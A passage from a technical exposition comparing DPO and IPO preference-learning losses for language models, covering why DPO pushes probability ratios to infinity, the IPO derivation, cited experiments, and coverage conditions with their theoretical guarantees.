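As $p$ approaches 1, this factor goes to infinity for every positive $\beta$. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it stays finite even if the policy never produces one of the responses. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between the two responses, the penalty for never producing the second is only $\beta\log 2$, while the gain in log-odds is unlimited. In this limit, setting $\beta=100$ to keep the policy close to the reference gives the same policy as setting $\beta=0.01$.

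### How a few labels look like certainty

People are seldom unanimous about two reasonable responses, but DPO fits the labels in the dataset, not the opinions of the whole population. Azar and colleagues give an example in which the true probability of preferring the better response is 0.8. With three labels, the probability that all of them favor the better response is $0.8^3\approx0.51$, and in that case DPO's best fit gives the worse response zero probability. Even with ten labels, all of them favor the better response 11% of the time.

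If a pair has only one label, the preference always looks certain in the data. When the true probability of preferring the better response is 0.8, the label favors the worse response one time in five, and DPO's best fit then assigns zero probability to the better response.

A reward model trained on the same labels would also need an infinite reward difference to fit them perfectly. According to Azar and colleagues, developers regularize reward models in practice, which leaves them underfitted, and the moderate rewards keep the second-stage policy close to the reference. Suppose the reward model reaches a difference of only 3 on a unanimous pair, so that it predicts a preference of 95%. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response over the other by about 20 at $\beta=1$ and by about $10^{13}$ at $\beta=0.1$. Underfitting therefore restores the influence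 of $\beta$ but doesn't guarantee a policy near the reference.

DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. A developer can stop DPO training early, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge, but then the number of training steps controls how far the policy moves from the reference policy, which $\beta$ was meant to control.

### Deriving the IPO loss

Azar and colleagues' remedy is to choose a bounded $\Psi$, and they take the simplest one, the identity $\Psi(q)=q$. The policy now maximizes the probability that people prefer its response to one from the data distribution, minus the KL penalty. The role of the reward passes to the win rate

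$$p^*(y\succ\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p^*(y\succ y')\big],$$

which always lies between 0 and 1.

One could estimate the win rate with a separate model and then run reinforcement learning, but Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid the expense of both stages. They define the log-ratio gap

$$h_\pi(y,y')=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')},$$

which measures how far training has moved the log-odds between two responses. DPO's margin is $\beta$ times this gap. For the optimal policy, every pair of responses satisfies

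$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y')=\frac{p^*(y\succ\mu)-p^*(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}.$$

A natural loss is the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over pairs from $\mu$. However, the dataset records only whether $y$ beat $y'$ ($I=1$) or didn't ($I=0$), not win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that putting $I/\beta$ on the right-hand side changes the expected loss only by a constant.

This substitution works on average, even though the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ in a single pair isn't a difference between two win rates. It works because the gap is one term for $y$ minus the same term for $y'$, and both responses are independent draws from $\mu$. When we expand the square and average, each response's term is multiplied by that response's average result against all opponents, which is its win rate.

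Each labeled pair enters the loss twice, once as a win for $y_w$ over $y_l$ and once as a loss for $y_l$ against $y_w$. Writing $h$ for $h_\pi(y_w,y_l)$, the two terms combine into

$$\frac12\left[\left(h-\frac1\beta\right)^2+h^2\right]=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The last term is constant, so the loss over $N$ labeled pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(h_i-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

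DPO's loss keeps decreasing as the gap grows, whereas IPO's loss reaches its minimum at a gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and then increases. If annotators disagree about a pair and a share $\hat p$ of them favor the first response, IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of $(\hat p-\tfrac12)/\beta$, because the opposing labels have targets with opposite signs.

The proof requires the two responses in each pair to be independent draws from the same distribution. In some of the Olmo 3 data, a large model wrote every chosen response and a much smaller one wrote every rejected response, so this condition fails. A developer can still minimize the IPO loss on such pairs, but the resulting model may not maximize the win rate minus the KL penalty.

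### What the finite target changes

For two responses, the optimal gap is $\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ under DPO and $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$ under IPO. The table shows both gaps at $\beta=0.1$ and the factor by which each method multiplies the reference policy's odds.

| Preference for the first response | DPO gap | DPO factor | IPO gap | IPO factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 | 55 |
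| 0.99 | 46 | $9\times10^{19}$ | 4.9 | 134 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 5.0 | 148 |

IPO's policy still strongly favors the preferred response at this setting. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference, a gap of 5 raises the preferred one's probability to 99.3%. At $\beta=1$, the same unanimous preference raises it to only 62%, and as $\beta$ increases further, the policy approaches the reference. So $\beta$ again controls how far the odds between the two responses move from the reference's odds.

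Comparing the methods at the same $\beta$ exaggerates their difference, though. Near a preference of 0.5, the log-odds change four times as fast as the probability, so for weak preferences DPO at $\beta=0.4$ behaves like IPO at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.4$, DPO's gaps are 5.5 at a preference of 0.9 and 11.5 at 0.99. The difference in scale explains much of the contrast at 0.9, but DPO's gap at a preference of 1 is infinite for any $\beta$.

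IPO also has drawbacks. It treats preferences of 0.9 and 0.99 almost alike, even when many labels support the distinction. Its target also depends on which responses the data distribution provides for comparison, whereas DPO's target doesn't under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose nine tenths of the responses from $\mu$ are gibberish and the rest are split equally between two good responses. People prefer one good response to the other 90% of the time, and both beat the gibberish every time, so their win rates differ by only 0.04. At $\beta=0.1$, the IPO gap between them is 0.4, a factor of 1.5 in the odds, while DPO's gap is still 22.

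In the example with responses A, B and C, three of four annotators preferred A to B, and $\beta$ was 1. The reference policy makes A 1.7 times as likely as B. DPO raises this ratio to 5, while IPO, with a gap of 0.25, raises it to about 2.1. If all four annotators had preferred A, DPO would have given B no probability, and IPO would have raised the ratio to 2.7.

### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few actions without a prompt. The policy had one adjustable score per action. They trained it for 18,000 steps using Adam, a learning rate of 0.01, and batches of nine pairs drawn with replacement, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

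In one experiment, the dataset had three actions and one label for each pair: $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$, and $a$ beat $c$. DPO ended up always choosing $a$, whatever the regularization weight. IPO still chose all three actions when regularization was strong. IPO's best policy for these labels can be calculated directly. With a uniform reference, it gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at $\beta=1$, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at $\beta=0.1$.

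Another experiment concerned an action that never wins. Azar and colleagues consider this the more common problem in real data, because with many possible responses and few labels, a response may appear once, lose, and never appear again. They report that DPO drove the action's probability to zero at every regularization weight, while under IPO the probability depended on the weight. However, the printed dataset contains only two pairs, $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $a$, and neither includes $c$, the action whose probability is supposed to fall. With those pairs, neither loss would change $c$'s score, so its probability would stay near its starting value. The reported curves make sense if $c$ lost a comparison. On that reading, the experiment supports IPO's treatment of responses with a poor record in a few comparisons, but provides no evidence about responses that nobody compared.

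The last experiment used four actions with preferences that no single ranking could explain. The fourth action beat each of the others 75% of the time. The first beat the second 99% of the time but lost to the other two 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at $\beta=0.1$, IPO favored the fourth action and DPO favored the first. They attribute this difference to the extreme value of 0.99, but their preference table doesn't support that explanation. Averaged over opponents drawn uniformly, the fourth action has log-odds of 0.82 and the first has 0.60, and the fourth also wins more often. A DPO policy fitted equally to all the pairs would therefore favor the fourth action too, so the reported difference presumably comes from the sampling of labels or the details of training.

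### IPO and responses outside the pairs

None of this limits the probability of a response that appears in no pair, and the comparison graph leaves as many free dimensions as it does for DPO. Azar and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. Their example has three actions, a uniform reference policy and a data distribution that produces only the first two actions. Every policy with the right ratio between those two minimizes the loss, so there are infinitely many minimizers.

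The theorem that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the data distribution and the reference policy have the same support, meaning they can produce exactly the same responses, and it establishes uniqueness only among policies with that support. It also applies to the population loss, whereas a finite dataset omits most responses even when the assumption holds.

Jiang and colleagues object to the claim that IPO always regularizes the policy towards the reference. They point out that IPO keeps the ratio $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ near the reference policy's ratio, but doesn't keep $\pi(y)$ near $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for any individual response. They think these ratio constraints fail to determine the policy in almost every practical case, and that the KL regularization therefore fails for IPO as it does for DPO.

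Song and colleagues turn the point into a formal result, their Proposition 4.2. They make a more generous assumption than in their result on DPO, where the implicit reward was only approximately right on the data. Here the policy exactly minimizes IPO's population loss, and people's preferences needn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The reference gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of one half each and never produces $y_3$. Minimizing the loss fixes the log of $\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2)$ and nothing else. (The published proof gives its value as $p/\beta$. Averaging over both orders of the pair gives $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$, but the argument works with either.)

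At $\beta=0.1$ and a preference of 0.9, for instance, a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.055, 0.001 and 0.944 minimizes IPO's loss, because the first two have the right ratio. Yet it nearly always produces the third response, which the reference never does. Its reverse KL is therefore infinite, and its value under the KL-regularized objective is minus infinity.

The objective from which Azar and colleagues derived the IPO loss doesn't allow such behavior, because its KL penalty applies to every response and no win rate can exceed 1. In the example with A, B and C, suppose A and B are equally common in the data. Their win rates are 0.625 and 0.375, and C's unknown win rate is between 0 and 1. At $\beta=1$, the policy that maximizes the objective gives C a probability between 0.13 and 0.28. Reinforcement learning with the estimated win rate as the reward would keep that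 protection, though at $\beta=0.1$ the range widens to between 0.0007 and 0.94. The IPO loss allows any probability for C at either value of $\beta$.

### When each pair has one label

The same pull towards infinite ratios explains the result that Fisch and colleagues prove for separate pairs with one label each. Each pair adds $-\log\sigma(m_i)$ to DPO's loss, and this term approaches zero only as the margin $m_i$ goes to infinity. With a separate parameter for each response, the policy can raise every margin without limit while the chosen responses keep as little as $10^{-50}$ of the probability. Fisch and colleagues call this an unusual form of overfitting, since an overfitted model normally reproduces its training examples too faithfully.

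On the same dataset, IPO would set the ratio of chosen to rejected probability in each pair to $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ times the reference policy's ratio, so rejected responses would keep some probability. But each pair's total probability could still be arbitrarily small, and nearly all the probability could again go to unlabeled responses.

If each response has its own parameter, we can't tell which unlabeled responses would gain probability. Fisch and colleagues study this question in a bag-of-words model, where a response's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it. They show that DPO steadily lowers an upper bound on the probability of the chosen response. Probability moves to strings that repeat a single word, the one whose count in the chosen response most exceeds its count in the rejected response.

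Suppose a model's vocabulary has three words, "very", "good" and "bad", which are initially equally likely, so each of the nine two-word responses has a probability of 11%. An annotator prefers "very good" to "very bad". Training raises the score of "good" and lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount, but leaves "very" unchanged because it occurs in both responses. As a result, "good good" gains the most, even though nobody labeled it.

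At $\beta=0.1$, by the time DPO predicts a 73% preference for "very good" over "very bad", the policy writes "good good" 98.7% of the time and "very good" 0.7% of the time. The margin is still finite at this point, so many labels split 73 to 27 would give the same result. IPO's target for a single label is less extreme, but at $\beta=0.1$ the policy still writes "good good" 84% of the time and "very good" only 7% of the time, which is less often than before training. Unlike a bag of words, a real language model takes word order and context into account, but the example shows that a modest gap between two labeled responses can accompany a large change in the probabilities of other responses.

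### Are certain preferences realistic?

Song and colleagues object that preferences can't be deterministic if true rewards are bounded, and this objection applies here too. If every reward lies between $-1$ and 1, no response is truly preferred to another more than 88% of the time. With enough labels on a pair, DPO's ratio for that pair would then be finite, and $\beta$ would affect it as intended.

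Bounding the rewards solves the problem for unlimited data, but DPO fits the observed labels. Even with bounded rewards, three labels for the same pair can agree by chance, and a pair with one label has no other label to disagree with it. Fisch and colleagues argue that their setting is closer to practice than it looks, because preference datasets often have only one or a few labels per pair, while the policy has billions of parameters.

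Their reply holds only if the network can fit each pair separately. Many pairs are similar, and a model that must treat similar pairs alike can't predict every label with near certainty when the labels conflict. Suppose 1,000 similar pairs have one label each, and the true probability of preferring the better response is 0.8. About 200 labels will favor the worse response, and a model that treats the pairs alike does best by predicting 0.8 for all of them. We would need experiments to tell whether a large network learns that average or memorizes the individual labels.

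### Squared and logistic loss on summaries

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, compared DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts. They started from a version already fine-tuned on human summaries, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the trained models' summaries against that version's on quality and conciseness. They tried $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each loss. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. The choice of $\beta$ made little difference to the squared loss, and they show its results at 0.5.

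Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. Quality peaked after roughly 2,000 training steps with both, then collapsed with the logistic loss but remained stable with the squared loss. Removing the reference policy from both losses produced the same contrast, though keeping it gave consistently better summaries with the squared loss.

The measured gaps match the argument of Azar and colleagues. In the last batch of training, the average log-ratio gap was 73.2 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 73.2 corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.93%, so the DPO model's preferences were nearly deterministic. The DPO gap multiplies the odds by about $6\times10^{31}$, compared with about 110 for IPO.

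Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as a policy moves away from the best one. They estimate it at 0.00066 for DPO at the end of training and 2.0 for IPO. DPO's logistic loss is almost flat at large margins, so a tiny improvement in the loss can come with a large change in the policy. For example, increasing the margin from 7 to 14 reduces the loss by less than 0.001, but at $\beta=0.1$ it raises the log-ratio gap from 70 to 140. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so a policy whose loss is close to the minimum must also have gaps close to the best ones.

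The comparison covers one task, one fairly small model and one automated judge. It also does not show how much of the collapse comes from extreme gaps within pairs and how much from responses outside them, since the two could grow together. Both the chosen and the rejected summaries became less likely during training under either loss. The decline was much milder with IPO's squared loss, but probability still moved away from the labeled responses.

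Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the squared loss also implies a less plausible model of people's choices. In their framework, it corresponds to a preference probability that rises linearly with the difference in reward, which can hold only over a limited range. Azar and colleagues avoid this assumption by treating the win rate itself as the goal.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy can be from the best one, and the bound improves as the curvature increases. The proof also assumes that the average squared error in the policy's log-probabilities, after centering, is at most a constant $C$ times larger on the best policy's responses than on the data. If the best policy often writes responses that are rare in the data, $C$ can be very large, and the squared loss doesn't reduce it.

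## Coverage conditions and what they guarantee

The constant $C$ in the bound by Agarwal and colleagues is a coverage coefficient. Theorists use several such coefficients, and the values for the same policy can differ by many orders of magnitude.

Song et al. and Huang et al. treat the reference policy as the data distribution. If another model generated the compared responses, the denominators below should use that model's probabilities instead.

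### How well the data cover one policy

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response once in a million attempts. Training raises its probability to 0.1, and all other responses keep their relative proportions. The reverse KL is then

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.999999}\approx 1.06$$

nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty for this change is only about 0.11 units of reward.

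The maximum density ratio is the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over all prompts and responses. Here it is $0.1/10^{-6}=100{,}000$. Huang and colleagues mainly use the $L_1$ coefficient, which averages the density ratio over the policy's own responses. For one prompt it is

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

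The rare response contributes $0.1\times100{,}000$ and the others together contribute 0.81, so the coefficient is about 10,000. The coefficient equals 1 for the reference policy and can't exceed the maximum ratio.

Even in 100,000 preference pairs for this one prompt, the response would appear 0.2 times on average, with an 82% chance of never appearing. A developer would need about 1.5 million pairs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The trained policy therefore gives a tenth of its probability to a response that annotators have probably never judged, although its reverse KL is only about 1.

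The table compares this change with two others.

| Change in one response's probability | Reverse KL | Maximum ratio | $L_1$ coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 0.1 | 1.06 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| One in a million to 1 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One in a trillion to one in a million | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 2 |

A response whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a million has a density ratio of a million, but the policy still produces it too rarely to affect average quality. Unlike the maximum ratio, the $L_1$ coefficient accounts for how rare the response is.

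The $L_1$ coefficient also has a direct statistical meaning. Let $e(y)$ be a reward model's error on response $y$. Rewriting an average over $\pi$ as a weighted average over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right]\le\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

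The average error on the policy's responses is therefore at most $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\pi}$ times the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. In the one-in-a-million case, this factor is 100. Huang and colleagues prove a version for errors in reward differences. A limit on reverse KL gives no such bound. With the same 1.06 nats, a policy can raise a response's probability from $10^{-16}$ to about 3%, which makes the factor about 3 million.

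### Which policies the data must cover

Let $\hat\pi$ be the trained policy and $\pi^*$ a policy we compare it with. If training relies on an estimated reward, $\hat\pi$ can do worse than $\pi^*$ because the estimate is too low on $\pi^*$'s responses or too high on $\hat\pi$'s. By the inequality above, the first error grows with $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$ and the second with $\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}$.

We can choose a well-covered $\pi^*$ for the comparison, but training determines $\hat\pi$ and tends to select policies whose rewards it overestimates. Unless a method keeps $\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}$ small, its guarantee has to depend on all-policy coverage, the largest coefficient of any policy that training could return. A method has a single-policy guarantee if the amount of data it needs depends only on $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$. Such a method returns a policy that does at least nearly as well as every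 policy the data cover well, including the reference, whose coefficient is 1.

Song and colleagues state the all-policy condition with the maximum ratio and call it global coverage. It holds with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ if

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy, prompt and response. If any distribution counts as a policy, one of them always writes the reference's least likely response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is one over the reference's smallest probability. In the one-in-a-million case it is at least a million.

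Their weaker condition, local KL-ball coverage, considers only policies near the reference. For a radius $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$, the coefficient $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}$ is the largest density ratio of any policy whose average reverse KL is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million under the reference, the coefficient at a radius of 1.06 nats is 100,000. The coefficient is always finite, because a policy with finite reverse KL never produces a response that the reference can't, but Song and colleagues warn that it can be enormous. A response that the policy produces with probability $p$ can have a density ratio of roughly $e^{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}/p}$. At 1.06 nats, a response produced 1% of the time could have a ratio of about $10^{46}$, if the reference gives any response a low enough probability.

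In the example with A, B and C, the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the responses in the pairs had been drawn from the reference, coverage would be good. The global coefficient would be 5, and the policy that is best when C is as good as B would have an $L_1$ coefficient of 1.25. A sample of eight responses from the reference would omit C 17% of the time, but a sample of 200 would almost never omit it. However, the actual pairs contain only A and B, so every policy that gives C any probability, including the best one, has an infinite coefficient relative to that data distribution.

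### Feature coverage

Density ratios treat responses as unrelated to each other. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use a coefficient that takes their similarities into account. They describe each response by a vector of features $\phi(x,y)$ and consider policies that multiply the reference probabilities by $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$, up to normalization. Let $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features in the responses of $\pi$. The coverage of $\pi'$ by $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which

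$$\mathbb{V}(\pi')\preceq C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi),$$

meaning that in no direction do the features of $\pi'$ vary more than $C$ times as much as those of $\pi$.

Suppose the only feature is 1 if a response contains a worked example and 0 otherwise. Half of the reference's responses contain one, and so does the one-in-a-million response. Raising that response's probability to 0.1 changes the feature's variance from 0.25 to 0.2475, so the coefficient is 0.99. If reward depends only on this feature, we can learn how good the rare response is from comparisons between common ones. If the rare response were the only one with a worked example, the variance would rise from $10^{-6}$ to 0.09 and the coefficient would be 90,000. Kim and colleagues show that the coefficient never exceeds the maximum density ratio but can be far smaller.

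Song and colleagues use a related definition that can be finite even for responses the data never include. With $\Sigma_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top]$, the coefficient of a policy is the average of $\phi(y)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(y)$ over its responses. Their example has three responses with feature vectors $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the data contain only the first two. If those two are equally common, a policy that always writes the third has a coefficient of 10, though its density ratio is infinite. The features change by the same amount from the first response to the second as from the second to the third, so if reward is linear in the features, comparing the first two determines the reward of the third relative to both.

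### Global coverage and DPO

Let $J$ be the KL-regularized objective with the true reward $r^*$, and let $\pi^*$ now be the policy that maximizes it. Song and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 assumes that DPO's implicit reward $\hat r$ has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference's responses. If global coverage also holds, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

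The proof starts from the fact that DPO's policy $\hat\pi$ maximizes the same objective with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$. If we compare the two policies under both rewards, the KL terms cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\big(r^*(y_1)-r^*(y_2)\big)-\big(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the average error in the reward difference between a response from $\pi^*$ and one from $\hat\pi$. An average can't exceed the root mean square, so bounding the mean squared error on such pairs is enough. The assumption bounds this error only for pairs drawn from the reference. Under global coverage, each response is at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as likely under either policy as under the reference, so a pair is at most $C_{\text{glo}}^2$ times as likely. The mean squared error therefore grows by at most a factor of $C_{\text{glo}}^2$,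 and its square root by at most $C_{\text{glo}}$.

We can check how tight these steps are in the one-in-a-million case. Suppose all responses are equally good, so that $\pi^*$ is the reference. At $\beta=0.1$, if the implicit reward is 1.16 too high on the rare response and correct elsewhere, the policy writes that response 10% of the time. The loss in $J$ is 0.106, all of it from the KL penalty, and the displayed inequality gives a bound of 0.116. For pairs drawn from the reference, the root-mean-square error is 0.0016. Multiplying this error by a global coefficient of a million gives a bound of about 1,600, which is useless. Huang and colleagues' inequality uses the trained policy's $L_1$ coefficient instead and gives 0.16. The global bound is loose almost entirely because it must hold for every possible policy.

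Song and colleagues describe global coverage as both necessary and sufficient for DPO. Their evidence that it is necessary is the three-response counterexample, which shows that DPO can fail when $C_{\text{glo}}$ is infinite, but not that the loss grows in proportion to $C_{\text{glo}}$ when it is large but finite.

### Local coverage and RLHF

For two-stage training, Theorem 4.2 replaces global coverage with local coverage. It assumes that the learned reward is accurate on the reference's responses and never exceeds $R'$ in absolute value, and that the second stage finds the policy that maximizes the learned objective. By the inequality from the discussion of separate reward models, the trained policy's reverse KL is then at most $2R'/\beta$. The same proof therefore needs coverage only for policies inside a ball of that radius, and it gives a loss of $O(C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon})$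 with $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}=2R'/\beta$. The best policy must also be inside the ball, which it is if the true rewards are also at most $R'$ in absolute value.

This argument doesn't apply to DPO because its implicit reward is unbounded. When the reference model can't produce some response, the global coefficient is infinite and the local one is finite, so the theorems give a guarantee for the other method but not for DPO.

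When the reference gives every response some probability, the local condition may be only slightly weaker than the global one. Suppose the least likely response has probability $10^{-16}$, so that $C_{\text{glo}}=10^{16}$, and rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. At $\beta=1$ the radius is 2, and a policy within it can give that response a probability of 0.06, which makes the local coefficient 6% of the global one. At $\beta=0.1$ the radius is 20, and the probability can be 0.56, which raises the local coefficient to 56% of the global one.

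RLHF has a better limit, which comes from the form of the optimal policy. Huang and colleagues note that this policy's density ratios can't exceed the exponential of the reward range divided by $\beta$. For rewards between $-1$ and 1, the limit is $e^{2/\beta}$, or 7.4 at $\beta=1$, however rare the response. Song and colleagues' proof also works with this number as the coefficient, so at $\beta=1$ the loss in $J$ is at most 7.4 times the root-mean-square error on reference pairs. At $\beta=0.1$ the limit rises to about 490 million.

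Small values of $\beta$ matter because Huang and colleagues judge a policy by its true reward, without subtracting a KL penalty. A large $\beta$ loses reward by holding the policy close to the reference even when the estimated reward is correct. They argue that $\beta$ has to shrink as the dataset grows to keep this loss acceptable, and that the exponential limit then becomes too large to guarantee anything.

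### Is one covered policy enough for KL regularization?

Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF would no longer have a guarantee if the data covered only the best policy $\pi^*$, because a policy with a bounded KL can still have exponentially large density ratios. They cite earlier work showing that an explicitly pessimistic algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee, but add that this algorithm is computationally intractable.

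An example from Huang and colleagues supports the conjecture. Suppose the dataset has $n$ preference pairs, sampled from a reference model that produces $a_0$ with probability $1/2$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$ otherwise. The true reward is 0.5 for $a_0$, 1 for $a_1$, and 0 for $a_2$ and $a_3$. The learner considers two reward functions: the true one and one that swaps the rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$. When $n$ is large, there is about a 14% chance that the dataset contains neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$. Both functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

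A policy that always writes $a_0$ has an $L_1$ coefficient of only 2 and earns a reward of 0.5. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, the KL-regularized policy for the wrong function writes $a_2$ 96% of the time and earns 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the untrained reference. DPO and two-stage training return this KL-regularized policy if they choose the wrong function. Increasing $\beta$ to 0.15 would raise its reward to 0.47, but Huang and colleagues report a more elaborate construction in which no value of $\beta$ works well.

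The example from Huang and colleagues shows that KL regularization can miss a good policy that the data cover well, but it doesn't settle the conjecture as Song and colleagues state it. Song and colleagues measure loss in the regularized objective and assume that the data cover the policy that maximizes it. Huang and colleagues measure true reward, and the covered policy in their example, which always writes $a_0$, doesn't maximize the regularized objective.

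### What the learner can recover from comparisons

In these theorems, recovering what the labelers wanted means learning the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Theorem 4.1 also holds if only those differences are accurate, because its proof compares responses in pairs. Song and colleagues cite a result that with $N$ comparisons and a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions,

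$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(r^*(y_1)-r^*(y_2)-\hat r(y_1)+\hat r(y_2)\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{c\,\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $c$ is a constant and $\kappa$ depends on how strongly the Bradley-Terry curve bends. The squared error falls in proportion to $1/N$, so a bound of the form $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ stays the same when $C$ grows tenfold only if the number of comparisons grows a hundredfold. A bound based on the $L_1$ coefficient grows with its square root, so ten times as many comparisons are enough.

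All of this assumes that one reward function explains the labels. Wills and colleagues study what happens when none does. They draw three responses independently from the data distribution and add the log-odds that the first is preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this sum is zero. They call the average of its square the triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$. They prove that the expected logistic loss of the best set of scores exceeds that of a predictor free to give any probability to any pair by at most $\mathcal{I}/24$, plus a term that vanishes if the model can represent the scores it needs.

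Suppose the data distribution gives A, B and C equal probability, and people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. The best scores are then equal, so DPO predicts 50% for every pair, and the best-fitting policy is the reference policy. The theorem limits the excess loss to 0.16, and the actual excess is 0.13. Neither more data nor a larger network can reduce it. If people instead prefer A to C 80% of the time, the limit falls to 0.018, and the best scores still rank the responses correctly.

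Wills and colleagues also bound the error of DPO trained on a finite sample, but only for comparisons from the same distribution as the training pairs. Their measure, contextual preference accuracy, is the probability that training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's. They state that this measure doesn't establish that the model writes better responses. In the original example, where annotators compared only A with B, the policy that writes C 99.4% of the time has the highest possible accuracy.

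### Preferences that no single reward explains

Without a reward function there may be no best response, so for general preferences Huang and colleagues aim for a minimax winner, a policy whose win rate against its strongest opponent is as high as possible. If any policy is allowed, a minimax winner wins at least half the time against every opponent. They measure how far a policy falls short with the duality gap, which is four times the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds 50%, and so is zero for a minimax winner.

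Their Theorem 7.1 proves that covering a minimax winner isn't enough to guarantee a small duality gap. There are two problems that differ only in people's preferences, and each has a minimax winner whose maximum density ratio is at most 2. Every algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of the two problems, however much data it receives. This holds even if the algorithm knows that one of the two sets of preferences is correct.

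A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, but the data contain only A and B, and people are split evenly between them. In one world, people prefer A to C 75% of the time and always prefer C to B, so always writing A is a minimax winner. In the other world, A and B swap roles, so always writing B is a minimax winner. The data look the same in both worlds. A policy that always writes A is safe in the first world but always loses to C in the second. The safest policy writes each response a third of the time, but in either world some opponent still beats it 58% of the time.

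If a single reward explained the labels, an even split between A and B would mean that both compare with C in the same way, so missing data about C couldn't affect the choice between them. With general preferences, we need to know how a policy performs against opponents that the data may not contain. One sufficient condition, unilateral coverage, limits the density ratios of pairs in which one response comes from a minimax winner and the other from any policy. Huang and colleagues also give a guarantee under a weaker condition, roughly that every policy has a nearly best opponent that the data cover.

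### Lower bounds for offline learning

These results leave open whether a better algorithm could learn the best policy from the same comparisons with less coverage. Earlier lower bounds, cited by Kim and colleagues, show that a learner may need roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient before it sees the best response even once. Kim and colleagues ask how quickly the error falls after that.

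They consider one prompt with $d$ responses, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and $n$ pairs drawn from a fixed base policy. The base policy can be any whose parameters are within a distance $R$ of the target's. Let $C$ be the worst feature coverage of the target by any such policy, which is of order $e^R$ in their construction. They prove that every method has, for some target,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]\gtrsim\min\left(\frac{C}{n},\frac{1}{d^2}\right),$$

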